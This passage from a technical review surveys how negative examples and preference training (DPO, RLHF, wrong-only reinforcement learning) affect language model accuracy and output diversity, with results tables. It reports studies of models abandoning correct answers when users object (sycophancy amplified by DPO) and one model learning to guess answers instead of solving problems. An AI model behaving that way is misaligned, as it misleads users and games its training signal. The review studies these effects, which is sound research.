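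Geng and colleagues saw a similar plateau in 21 pairings of Qwen models. Performance improved with the gap in quality until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Many of Pan and colleagues' pairs may already have been past that point, which would help explain why they found that widening the gap adds little while Geng and colleagues emphasise it. Gap size isn't the only condition for improvement. Preferring a 72B model's answers to those of a 14B or 32B model made the student worse, and training lowered the probability of both responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that making responses much better than the student's own less likely removes good behaviour.

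### Plausible wrong answers

Close pairs can be informative when the worse answer is definitely wrong. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) trained one copy of Mistral-7B on correct answers to multiple-choice science questions and another on incorrect ones. Their combined system, Likra, scores each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second.

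SFT on 6,615 correct answers raised accuracy from 60% to 66%, while Likra reached 81%. Most of Likra's gain came within the first few hundred examples. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one. Likra worked about as well when the base model, without fine-tuning, replaced the copy trained on correct answers.

Plausible wrong answers to the same question helped the most. Answers to other science questions helped less, and even phrases from an unrelated test raised accuracy to 70%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting for how likely a piece of text is regardless of the question. Hamdan and Yuret argue that the model already had the relevant knowledge, because a few hundred wrong answers could hardly supply it.

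Likra shows that wrong answers contain useful information, but it doesn't test a negative gradient. Training only raises the probability of each copy's own examples, and the system subtracts one copy's score from the other's when it chooses an answer. This separation may be why near-misses help Likra but can cause likelihood displacement in DPO. Likra also can't easily generate text, so the results apply only to choosing among given answers.

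### Mistakes the model actually makes

A model learns little from negative examples it already avoids. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) tested this on motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps clients find their own reasons to change. When a client resists, a counsellor can fail by giving up on the goal or by arguing. The study built training sets with the same preferred responses, varying only which of these failures the dispreferred responses showed.

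Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on conversations from 298 points in real counselling transcripts and tested it on 142 other points. A judge model compared each trained version with the original on persistence towards the goal and respect for the client's position. A score of 50% means no change from the original.

| Version | Persistence wins, % | Respect wins, % |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction, no training | 45 | 81 |
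| SFT on preferred responses | 35 | 52 |
| DPO against giving up | 52 | 53 |
| DPO against both failures | 42 | 58 |
| DPO against arguing | 40 | 61 |

Arguing appeared in 35% of the original model's sampled responses, and giving up in only 8.5%. Penalising arguing changed the model's behaviour, while penalising giving up had no significant effect. Scripted examples of bad counselling were even less useful. DPO trained the model to rank them below good responses, but its replies did not change until the negatives were taken from its own samples.

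Pan and colleagues found a related benefit on UltraFeedback. When they mixed in 10% on-policy data, with the model's own responses as negatives and preferred responses of equal quality, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. This gain was larger than the gain from making the off-policy negatives worse, though the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points.

In the counselling results, DPO against arguing made the model more respectful but less persistent, and Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in persistence to the penalty on arguing. SFT on the same preferred responses reduced persistence at least as much, so those responses may be part of the cause. A plain written instruction made the model more respectful than any of the training did and had no significant effect on persistence. Human coders often disagreed about persistence, so that measure is less reliable than the one for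 respect.

### Tasks where SFT did as well or better

In some specialised tasks, negative examples did not help or made results worse. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) trained models to fill gaps in computer code. SFT on the correct completions scored within about one point of ORPO, which combines SFT with a contrast between the correct and incorrect completions. DPO on the same pairs collapsed. The task requires the model to stop exactly at the end of the gap, and training it to avoid the incorrect completion can favour text that runs past that point.

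*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) also found that DPO did worse than SFT. A likely reason is that the dispreferred responses satisfied some of the instructions, so penalising them discouraged partly correct behaviour.

Results can vary even within one project. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), several teams wrote their own training data from a set of norms. One team's model, trained with SFT and then DPO, won 15 and lost 16 of 150 comparisons with the SFT model, and the rest were ties or joint failures. Another team's DPO model won 40 and lost 22 of 100 comparisons on the other teams' prompts.

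Poor results after DPO aren't always caused by the dispreferred responses. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. DPO on *Olmo 3*'s preference pairs at first gave the model lower accuracy than SFT alone. The report links the problem to a mechanism that balances the load between subnetworks, which changed the main subnetwork for 54% of tokens. Turning this mechanism off during DPO reduced that figure to 5%, and the model became more helpful without losing its reasoning ability.

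### Unintended lessons from the contrast

The evidence on harmlessness is mixed so far. Training a model with D2O on responses that humans had labelled as bad made it less harmful, while DPO on pairs of similar refusals made models refuse less often. DPO can also teach a model any consistent difference between the preferred and dispreferred responses, including one that nobody intended.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) studies models that abandon a correct answer when a user objects. The researchers used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly and followed each with 11 different objections. The SFT version of Olmo-3-7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time, and the DPO version did so 32% of the time.

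About half of the DPO data paired preferred answers from Qwen3-32B with dispreferred ones from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give way. A model trained only on these pairs gave way 35% of the time, and swapping the labels reduced the rate to 0.6%. SFT on the preferred responses raised the rate less than half as much as DPO, while six other contrastive methods, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, raised it at least as much as DPO. The dispreferred responses therefore made a side effect of the preferred ones considerably worse.

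The training data contained no obvious examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn, and filtering out as many as 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Blank and colleagues saw smaller increases when GPT-4.1 picked the preferred and dispreferred responses from a pool of 23 models, where one very sycophantic model is less likely to supply all the preferred responses.

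## How much diversity preference training removes

Estimates of how much variety preference training removes differ widely depending on the task, the earlier training and the measure of variety. A single DPO run on one version of Olmo 3 removed more than two-thirds of the variety in the model's answers on a code-reasoning test but made its answers to arithmetic problems a third more varied.

### RLHF compared with SFT

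Kirk and colleagues made the first detailed comparison in 2023. They trained LLaMA-7B with SFT on about 120,000 Reddit posts and summaries, then trained it further with RLHF, using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. A third system, best-of-16, drew 16 summaries from the unchanged SFT model and returned the one with the highest reward score.

GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summaries above the SFT model's, both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which were unlike the training data. But the RLHF model's 16 summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Diversity across summaries of different posts fell only slightly. A classifier that detects contradictions found no meaningful difference in diversity between the models, either within or across posts.

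Best-of-16's summaries of different posts were about as varied as SFT's, or more so, although the same reward model had selected them. The reward model's preferences therefore can't fully explain the drop in diversity across posts, and something in the reinforcement learning must have contributed. One possible cause is that the training lowers the probability of below-average samples, but the RLHF model may also have moved further from the SFT model than best-of-16 can.

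Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which should preserve diversity by keeping the policy closer to the more varied SFT model, but both quality and per-prompt diversity fell. They found the same main pattern in OPT models of five sizes, but saw no meaningful differences between instruction-following models. The diversity measures suit short outputs, and RLHF models tend to produce longer ones, so the measures may have missed a real difference.

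A later study, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), reports that response entropy fell continuously during training. The study's method ended with lower entropy than the baseline on tasks where the grader had the correct answer, and higher entropy on tasks where the grader didn't.

### Three training routes from one base model

The most detailed stage-by-stage measurements come from Karouzos and colleagues, who tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. These were the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct branches, and six "RL-Zero" models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. For the Think models, they removed the written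 reasoning and measured only the final answers.

The table shows how much of the base model's mean embedding distance was left after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

| Branch | After SFT, % | After DPO, % | After reinforcement learning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93 |

In the Think branch, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO only 4%. In the Instruct branch, SFT removed 38% and DPO 23%. DPO therefore removed about a tenth of the diversity left after SFT in the Think branch, and more than a third in the Instruct branch.

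Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, so the 38% loss reported for Instruct is not an independent estimate of SFT's effect. This second round of SFT raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level, and DPO then lowered it to 39%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to broader data, since Instruct's examples came from several sources and Think's from only two teacher models. They acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may also have contributed.

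They also suggest that DPO had little effect on Think because both responses in each pair were already close to the model's usual output, which would make the gradients small. This is doubtful because DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, and many of the responses came from Qwen models, so they may not have resembled Olmo's own output. Think may instead have had little diversity left to lose. The two branches' DPO data also differed, since Instruct's included multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models.

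Reinforcement learning penalises wrong answers, but RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that doing so is harmless, because most of these models had changed little. All six RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In stories, RL-Zero kept all of the base model's diversity but won only about half of its comparisons with the base model.

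One RL-Zero model trained longer on code solved about two-thirds of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, while the base model solved fewer than a fifth. Its outputs as a whole were slightly more diverse than the base model's (0.44 compared with 0.41), but its correct outputs were less diverse (0.07 compared with 0.12).

Karouzos and colleagues forced Think to skip its reasoning to test whether reasoning before answering made its answers alike. They report that diversity did not recover, and their scores on most tasks support this. But diversity roughly doubled on the three summarisation tasks, rising from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, for example. The share of summaries of those articles that a judge model preferred to the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the added diversity probably came from worse summaries.

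### Narrowing during supervised training

SFT doesn't use negative examples, yet it caused nearly all of the diversity loss in the Think branch. Other experiments also show outputs becoming less diverse during SFT, sometimes for little benefit. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, going from moderate to excessive SFT cut token entropy by 87%, while single-sample accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose only from 15.2% to 15.8%. After excessive SFT, the model put almost all of its probability on a single token.

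The loss can also be temporary. Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

They divide the model's collision probability, the chance that two of its answers match, by that of the people it should imitate. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people. If people split evenly between two answers, two of their answers match half the time. If the model splits 80 to 20, two of its answers match 68% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.36.

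Before training, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio was fairly close to 1 on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion. Fine-tuning on a small number of real answers raised the ratio to 2.22, which cut the model's effective number of answers by more than half. With more data, the ratio fell again, and beyond roughly 3,000 examples it stayed within 10% of the human level.

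The similarity of Think's SFT examples is a more likely explanation for its loss of diversity than a lack of data. SFT teaches a model to reproduce its teachers' distribution, and Think's SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) changes the SFT objective to protect diversity.

### Wrong answers removed and right answers narrowed

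Part of the lost diversity consists of mistakes, which are not worth keeping. Karouzos and colleagues scored diversity separately for all outputs and for correct ones, which gives an estimate of how much of the loss remains when only correct outputs are counted. The share was 83.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and less than 10% for HumanEval.

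For MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, they report 38%. But the average scores they publish imply 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think, so 38% may be the share that came from errors. The correct-only score used in all of these estimates requires at least two correct answers to a problem, so the base model's score covers fewer and probably easier problems than the trained models' scores. If easy problems have less varied solutions, the method underestimates how much the correct answers narrowed.

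Those percentages cover all of training, so the scores before and after DPO better show the effect of preference training itself. The table gives the mean embedding distance for all outputs and for correct ones. CRUXEval is the code-reasoning test, in which a model predicts a program's output.

| Task | Think, all | Think, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.061 → 0.052 | 0.060 → 0.049 | 0.105 → 0.141 | 0.098 → 0.137 |
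| MATH algebra | 0.054 → 0.061 | 0.051 → 0.053 | 0.132 → 0.071 | 0.110 → 0.067 |
| MATH geometry | 0.107 → 0.114 | 0.080 → 0.082 | 0.179 → 0.096 | 0.140 → 0.082 |
| IFEval | 0.191 → 0.165 | 0.180 → 0.159 | 0.172 → 0.154 | 0.171 → 0.155 |
| MBPP | 0.081 → 0.084 | 0.058 → 0.067 | 0.111 → 0.073 | 0.098 → 0.059 |
| CRUXEval | 0.095 → 0.076 | 0.076 → 0.056 | 0.218 → 0.068 | 0.177 → 0.168 |

In the Instruct branch, DPO cut diversity among correct answers by about 40% on algebra, geometry and MBPP. Accuracy fell from 56% to 51% on algebra and hardly improved on the other two, so the lost diversity was not a trade-off for better answers. This is the clearest sign in the Olmo data that DPO can narrow a model's outputs in an unwanted way.

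The effect varies across the other rows. On CRUXEval, Instruct's diversity collapsed among all outputs but barely changed among correct ones, so DPO mainly made its wrong answers more alike. On GSM8K, DPO made Instruct's correct answers more varied, but the reinforcement learning stage then removed more diversity than DPO had added. Think's scores rose slightly on algebra, geometry and MBPP.

Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so nobody can divide the loss this way. Think kept only 37% of the base model's diversity on stories and 22% on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects. Judge models strongly preferred the trained models' answers on both. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures can show that answers have become more alike, but not which viewpoints have disappeared.

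Some of the lost variety was useful. When the base model answered each GSM8K problem 16 times and took a majority vote, its accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. Think gained only 0.4 points because its samples nearly always agreed. Two other models each solved about 49% of the algebra problems. The one with twice the diversity among correct answers gained 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. This doesn't prove that varied correct solutions caused the larger gain, because a vote counts only final answers. Wrong answers that disagree with one another would also help the correct answer win.

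### Counting only usable outputs

Shypula and colleagues judge preference training more favourably because they give no credit for outputs that don't work. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts, which describe an input and ask for any function that processes it. Each model generated 32 programs per prompt. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs counted as having the same meaning if their results always matched. This check doesn't use another language model to judge the programs.

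The researchers compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They also asked for stories from 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the stories' quality and similarity. The table shows Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by their typical spread. Positive numbers mean the preference-trained models scored higher than the SFT models, and values above 0.8 count as large.

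| Measure | Code, DPO | Code, reinforcement learning | Stories, DPO | Stories, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | 0.51 (not significant) | 3.19 | 1.52 | 5.79 |
| Diversity, counting quality | 0.39 (not significant) | 2.49 | 0.96 | 2.76 |
| Diversity of meaning, ignoring quality | −1.52 | −2.29 | −1.61 | −4.67 |
| Diversity of wording | −0.63 | −1.20 | 1.12 | 3.60 |

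Preference training reduced diversity of meaning in every column on the measure that ignores quality. It increased diversity on the measure that includes quality, although the increase for DPO on code could be due to chance.

Both results can hold at once, because a model can write more distinct working programs while its working programs also repeat each other more often. For example, 12 of an SFT model's 32 programs might run, and 11 of those might do different things. After reinforcement learning, 28 might run, and 17 of those might do different things. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Among valid programs, models trained with reinforcement learning repeated themselves much more than SFT models (d = −3.12).

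Their combined measures depend heavily on quality. The story score multiplies the dissimilarity of two stories by the quality of each, so raising both qualities from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the score 2.56 times as high, even if the stories are just as similar. For code, they also define a pairwise version that treats a working program and a broken one as different. If half of a model's 32 programs were broken and the other half were copies of one working program, this version would give a score of 0.52.

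The right measure of diversity therefore depends on the use. Someone generating a fixed number of test programs benefits from every distinct program that runs, while someone reading a few good stories in the hope of different ideas is more affected by repetition among the good outputs.

### Wording, meaning and structure

In Olmo 3, DPO made outputs more varied in wording but less varied in meaning on most tasks. Between SFT and DPO, the length-adjusted n-gram score, which tracks wording, rose on 13 of 15 tasks in the Think branch and 12 of 15 in Instruct. The mean embedding distance, which tracks meaning, fell on 12 tasks in Think and 14 in Instruct. Over all of training, wording became less varied in only a few cases, such as Think's answers to arithmetic and algebra problems.

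Kirk and colleagues' RLHF model lost diversity on both measures when it summarised Reddit posts. On the same task, Olmo's DPO stages slightly raised the n-gram diversity score, from 0.76 to 0.79 in Think and from 0.69 to 0.71 in Instruct. Preference training therefore doesn't always make wording less varied, though the two projects used different models, training methods and temperatures.

Even measures of content can give conflicting results for programs. Karouzos and colleagues compared correct MBPP programs using ordinary text embeddings, embeddings from a network trained on code, and syntax trees, which represent the programs' structure. The table shows how DPO changed each score.

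| Measure of correct programs | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 0.058 → 0.067 | 0.098 → 0.059 |
| Code embeddings | 0.124 → 0.162 | 0.179 → 0.118 |
| Syntax trees | 0.533 → 0.611 | 0.683 → 0.777 |

Instruct's programs became more alike by both kinds of embedding but more different in structure. In Think, all three measures of diversity rose. Whether DPO appears to narrow or widen a model's solutions may therefore depend on the measure used.

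On PRISM, Think's answers still contradicted one another slightly more often than they implied one another, while Instruct's did the reverse. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether Think's answers had kept a wider range of opinions or were only less consistent.

### Sampling temperature

The diversity loss measured at one temperature may not hold at another. Suppose an SFT model chooses between two one-token answers 60% and 40% of the time, and preference training changes the split to 80% and 20%. At a temperature of 1, two samples differ 48% of the time before training and 32% afterwards, a loss of one third. At a temperature of 0.6, the same models have splits of 66–34 and 91–9, so two samples differ 45% of the time before training and 16% afterwards, a loss of nearly two-thirds.

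Kirk and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 for their diversity tests, while Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6. To check their choice, Karouzos and colleagues also sampled the base model at its recommended setting, which has a temperature of 1 and a different cut-off for unlikely tokens. The model's diversity of meaning was 11% lower on average at their setting than at the recommended one, a drop they consider small beside the 62% lost at SFT. But they tested only the base model, and a sharper distribution can react more strongly to temperature, as the example shows, so the loss at a temperature of 1 remains uncertain.

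Shypula and colleagues sampled three Llama 3.1 models at a range of temperatures. The base model looked the most diverse when they ignored quality, even though very few of its programs ran. Their measure combining quality and diversity was low at both extremes, because very low temperatures produce copies and very high ones produce broken programs. A fair comparison might therefore let each model use its own best temperature.

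### Models that are too varied

All of these comparisons use the base or SFT model as the standard, which may itself be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues call this over-dispersion and found it in code. They asked four models to solve problems from CodeNet, a collection of human programming solutions, and compared the similarity among each model's programs with the similarity among accepted human submissions. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. The models' median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 before fine-tuning.

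SFT on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1, making the Qwen models less varied and the Gemma models more varied. Losing some diversity is an improvement for a model that starts out too varied. But on the opinion surveys, three of the four models already repeated themselves more than people did, so losing more diversity would have made them less representative.

Some of the over-dispersion in code may come from errors, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. The experiments involved no preference training, so they show why a target matters but not whether DPO moves a model towards or away from it.

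### Comparisons on the same data

None of these studies isolates the effect of the dispreferred response. Between Olmo 3's SFT and DPO stages, the training method, the prompts, the responses and the models that wrote them all changed. Shypula and colleagues compared released models, so their comparison has the same limitation. They also labelled each model by its last major stage, so some of their reinforcement learning models had also been through DPO. Kirk and colleagues used the same collection of Reddit posts throughout, but they trained the SFT model on human summaries and the RLHF model on its own samples, scored by a reward model. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity after each stage in a controlled series of models. This can show which stage reduced diversity, but it can't separate the effect of the rejected responses from that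 of everything else that changes between stages.

A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same pairs, one with SFT and one with DPO, and measure how varied their answers are. A limited search found no published study that does this, although researchers have often compared the two methods on quality.

The nearest candidate, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), is by the same team as the Olmo study and compares DPO, KTO, PPO, GRPO and ORPO. All five methods can make responses less likely, so differences between them are little evidence of what would happen without that effect. Karouzos and colleagues summarise the main result as being that how developers adapt a model to a new domain matters more than which of these objectives they choose.

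Even the two-copy experiment would need to account for quality, because DPO usually changes a model's quality as well as its diversity. A better model may give less varied answers simply because it makes fewer mistakes. Researchers could compare the copies at the same win rate, or measure diversity only among correct answers. They would also need to vary the amount of training, since comparing a short DPO run with a long SFT run could make SFT appear to reduce diversity more. Olmo 3's developers have published the preference pairs and pre-DPO checkpoints needed for such a test.

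## Training on wrong answers in mathematics and other checkable tasks

In mathematics, a program can check each answer, so researchers can train one copy of a model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones, with the same prompts and the same starting model. This is close to the two-copy experiment that is missing for preference data. Several teams have done this in mathematics since 2025, with conflicting results. Training on wrong answers alone made the model more accurate and kept its outputs varied in some runs, but in others the model learned nothing or began to write garbled text.

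These experiments label answers by correctness rather than preference, so the negative examples are real mistakes rather than good answers that lost to better ones. The examples are also on-policy, meaning that the model being trained generated them. All correct answers earn the same reward, which rules out majority amplification as a cause of lost variety. Results from mathematics should therefore carry over best to preference training that uses fresh samples and clear failures, and least well to training on fixed pairs of acceptable responses.

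### Correct answers only, wrong answers only, or both

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. The model wrote eight answers to each problem at a temperature of 1. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong answer −1. Zhu and colleagues compared training on only the correct answers, training on only the wrong ones, and three methods that used both: PPO, GRPO and their own Weighted-REINFORCE, which multiplied the reward for correct answers by 0.1.

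The table gives pass@k in per cent, based on 256 answers to each test problem.

| Training | MATH, k=1 | MATH, k=8 | MATH, k=256 | AIME 2025, k=1 | AIME 2025, k=256 | AMC23, k=1 | AMC23, k=256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
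| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training only on correct answers improved the model's first attempts, but on MATH it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when given four or more attempts at each. With 256 attempts, it solved about 285 fewer of the 5,000 test problems, a drop of 5.7 percentage points. Training only on wrong answers raised first-attempt accuracy by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did, and did not reduce accuracy with 256 attempts.

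The other two tests are too small to rank the methods. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. With 256 attempts at each problem, the model solved 14 before training, 15 after GRPO, 16 after wrong-only training and 17 after Weighted-REINFORCE.

Token entropy on the test problems stayed close to its original level throughout wrong-only training. It dropped quickly under correct-only training and more gradually under GRPO and PPO, with a slight rebound late in the PPO run. After correct-only training, the model also got all eight sampled answers right on the most problems, a sign of growing confidence in solutions it had already found. Zhu and colleagues use entropy to measure diversity, although it does so only indirectly.

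The comparison with GRPO is slightly uneven. GRPO and PPO were trained with a small KL penalty, while the one-sided runs had none because they worked better without it. The one-sided runs also learned from fewer answers per batch.

The contrast was sharper in a second model, Qwen3-4B. This model can write out long reasoning before it answers, but Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off. Wrong-only training brought its MATH score to 94.0% at k=1 and 98.0% at k=64, close to its scores with the mode on (94.5% and 97.8%). GRPO did equally well. Correct-only training brought no improvement and lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. The model already had the ability, so discouraging its failures was enough to bring it out. Rewarding its usual successes only reinforced its usual behaviour.

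Zhu and colleagues report in an appendix that wrong-only training helped at first, but performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates. Weighted-REINFORCE avoided this decline. They suggest that wrong-only training might serve as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Two losses with the same average gradient

The gap between the two one-sided runs is surprising, because rewarding or penalising every on-policy sample equally has no effect on average. If $p$ is the model's chance of solving a problem, the two kinds of training should therefore change the model in the same way:

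$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla p = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals one for answers of the named kind and zero for the rest. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to compare many ways of weighting answers.

The identity describes an average over everything the current policy might write. Any difference between the two runs must come from something this average leaves out, such as noise in a small sample, the optimiser, clipping, the weighting of long and short answers, or a mismatch between the distribution that produces the samples and the one that training adjusts. Arguments that negative updates inherently preserve or destroy variety are incomplete, because positive updates have exactly the same effect on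 average.

Noise alone could explain much of why training only on correct answers reduces diversity more than training only on wrong ones. If the model solves a problem nine times in ten, correct-only training raises the probability of nine sampled answers for each one that wrong-only training lowers, and most of the nine changes cancel out. If right and wrong answers move the parameters by similar amounts, the correct-only update has about nine times the variance for the same average change. Random changes can narrow a distribution because a solution that loses probability by chance appears less often and has fewer opportunities to regain it.

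On a problem the model solves one time in fifty, wrong-only training instead has 49 times the variance of correct-only training. This is an inference from the identity, and it predicts that wrong-only training will work on tasks the model already does fairly well and fail on tasks it can barely do.

### Other models and harder tasks

Zhu and colleagues' result has held up on the model they used and weakened on others. *Beyond the Sampled Token* repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the harder MATH problems, and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using easier ones. The table shows its averages over six mathematics tests, in per cent.

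| Training | Qwen, k=1 | Qwen, k=256 | Llama, k=1 | Llama, k=256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 76.4 | 14.2 | 68.9 |
| Correct only | 39.5 | 72.5 | 20.6 | 67.8 |
| Wrong only | 39.5 | 80.3 | 22.5 | 69.7 |
| GRPO | 41.7 | 76.1 | 23.3 | 69.5 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 41.5 | 80.2 | 22.4 | 68.1 |

Training only on wrong answers beat GRPO by 4.2 points at k=256 on Qwen but by only 0.2 points on Llama, where Weighted-REINFORCE scored below the untrained model.

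Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found the benefit in only one of three models. They compared training on only correct or only wrong answers with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO that learns from both. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, wrong-only training matched DAPO's pass@32. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, both wrong-only and correct-only training hurt performance, although wrong-only training did better on unseen problems.

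Qwen3-8B-Base fared worst. Under wrong-only training, its reward fluctuated without steady progress, and it eventually produced garbled characters. Correct-only training also failed, as accuracy dropped sharply and then recovered because the model learned to guess answers without working through the problems.

Tang and colleagues also counted the word sequences in each model's answers that had not appeared earlier in training. Training only on wrong answers produced the most new sequences and training only on correct answers the fewest, which they interpret as exploration of new reasoning. But the count is a doubtful measure of useful variety. Wrong-only training also made answers longer, which could raise the count, and garbled text contains many new sequences too.

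The clearest failures are on logic puzzles. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two models for 300 steps on mathematics and, separately, on SynLogic, a set of computer-generated puzzles. They also tested the puzzle-trained models on other tasks, including the logic questions in the KOR-Bench benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Training | MATH500 | SynLogic | KOR-Bench logic |
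|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| | Correct only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 31.2 |
| | Wrong only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| | DAPO | 71.0 | 42.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 32.5 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| | Correct only | 35.7 | 13.0 | 34.4 |
| | Wrong only | 36.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| | DAPO | 38.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 |

Training only on wrong answers nearly matched DAPO in mathematics. It achieved nothing on the puzzles, where training only on correct answers worked. Token entropy still stayed high on the puzzles, so there it reflected confusion more than a range of good approaches.

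Wu and colleagues conclude that wrong-only training works when a model is already strong at a task, as measured by pass@k. Their Llama result fits this conclusion poorly. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet it gained 4.4 points on MATH500 from wrong-only training, more than from correct-only training. The chance of success on a single attempt may be a better guide, because when nearly all of a model's answers are wrong, penalizing one of them gives almost no information about the right answer. Before training, Llama solved about a third of the MATH500 problems but fewer than one in a hundred SynLogic puzzles.

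Memorised test questions might also explain why Qwen models respond so well to weak training signals. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for Llama. But Wu and colleagues also saw gains on tasks with no sign of memorisation. On KOR-Bench's counterfactual questions, for example, wrong-only training raised Qwen's accuracy from 17% to 37%.

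### The balance in Weighted-REINFORCE

Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives a small reward for correct answers, can still make a model worse at hard tasks. In *Beyond the Sampled Token*, Qwen2.5-7B solved 3.1% of SynLogic puzzles on the first attempt and 28.7% within 128 attempts before training. These figures fell to 0.8% and 3.9% after Weighted-REINFORCE, but rose to 34.0% and 48.6% after GRPO. Weighted-REINFORCE also lowered first-attempt accuracy on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, from 42.4% to 15.4%.

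The collapse probably happened because the method's balance between correct and wrong answers depends on how often the model succeeds. At accuracy $p$, the total weight is $0.1p$ on correct answers and $1-p$ on wrong ones. At the 77% accuracy that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached on MATH, correct answers get a third as much weight as wrong ones. At 3% accuracy they get about one three-hundredth as much, so the model trains almost entirely on wrong answers. In GRPO, by contrast, the weights on right and wrong answers cancel in every group, whatever the accuracy.

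The same conversion makes the published settings look more consistent. Tang and colleagues tried several multipliers on DAPO's already balanced weights and got the best validation results with half as much weight on correct answers as on wrong ones. Only the ratio seemed to matter, since doubling the weight on correct answers had about the same effect as halving the weight on wrong ones. Decugis and colleagues settled on correct-to-wrong ratios of 0.3 to 0.5 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.8 for one with 32 billion. Zhu and colleagues' multiplier of 0.1 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.17 at the start of training on MATH and 0.33 at the end. All three teams therefore gave wrong answers more weight than correct ones, but none by as much as ten to one.

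### Evidence that penalties narrow the output

Other researchers argue that penalising wrong answers narrows a model's output through the squeezing effect. Much of their evidence doesn't isolate the penalties.

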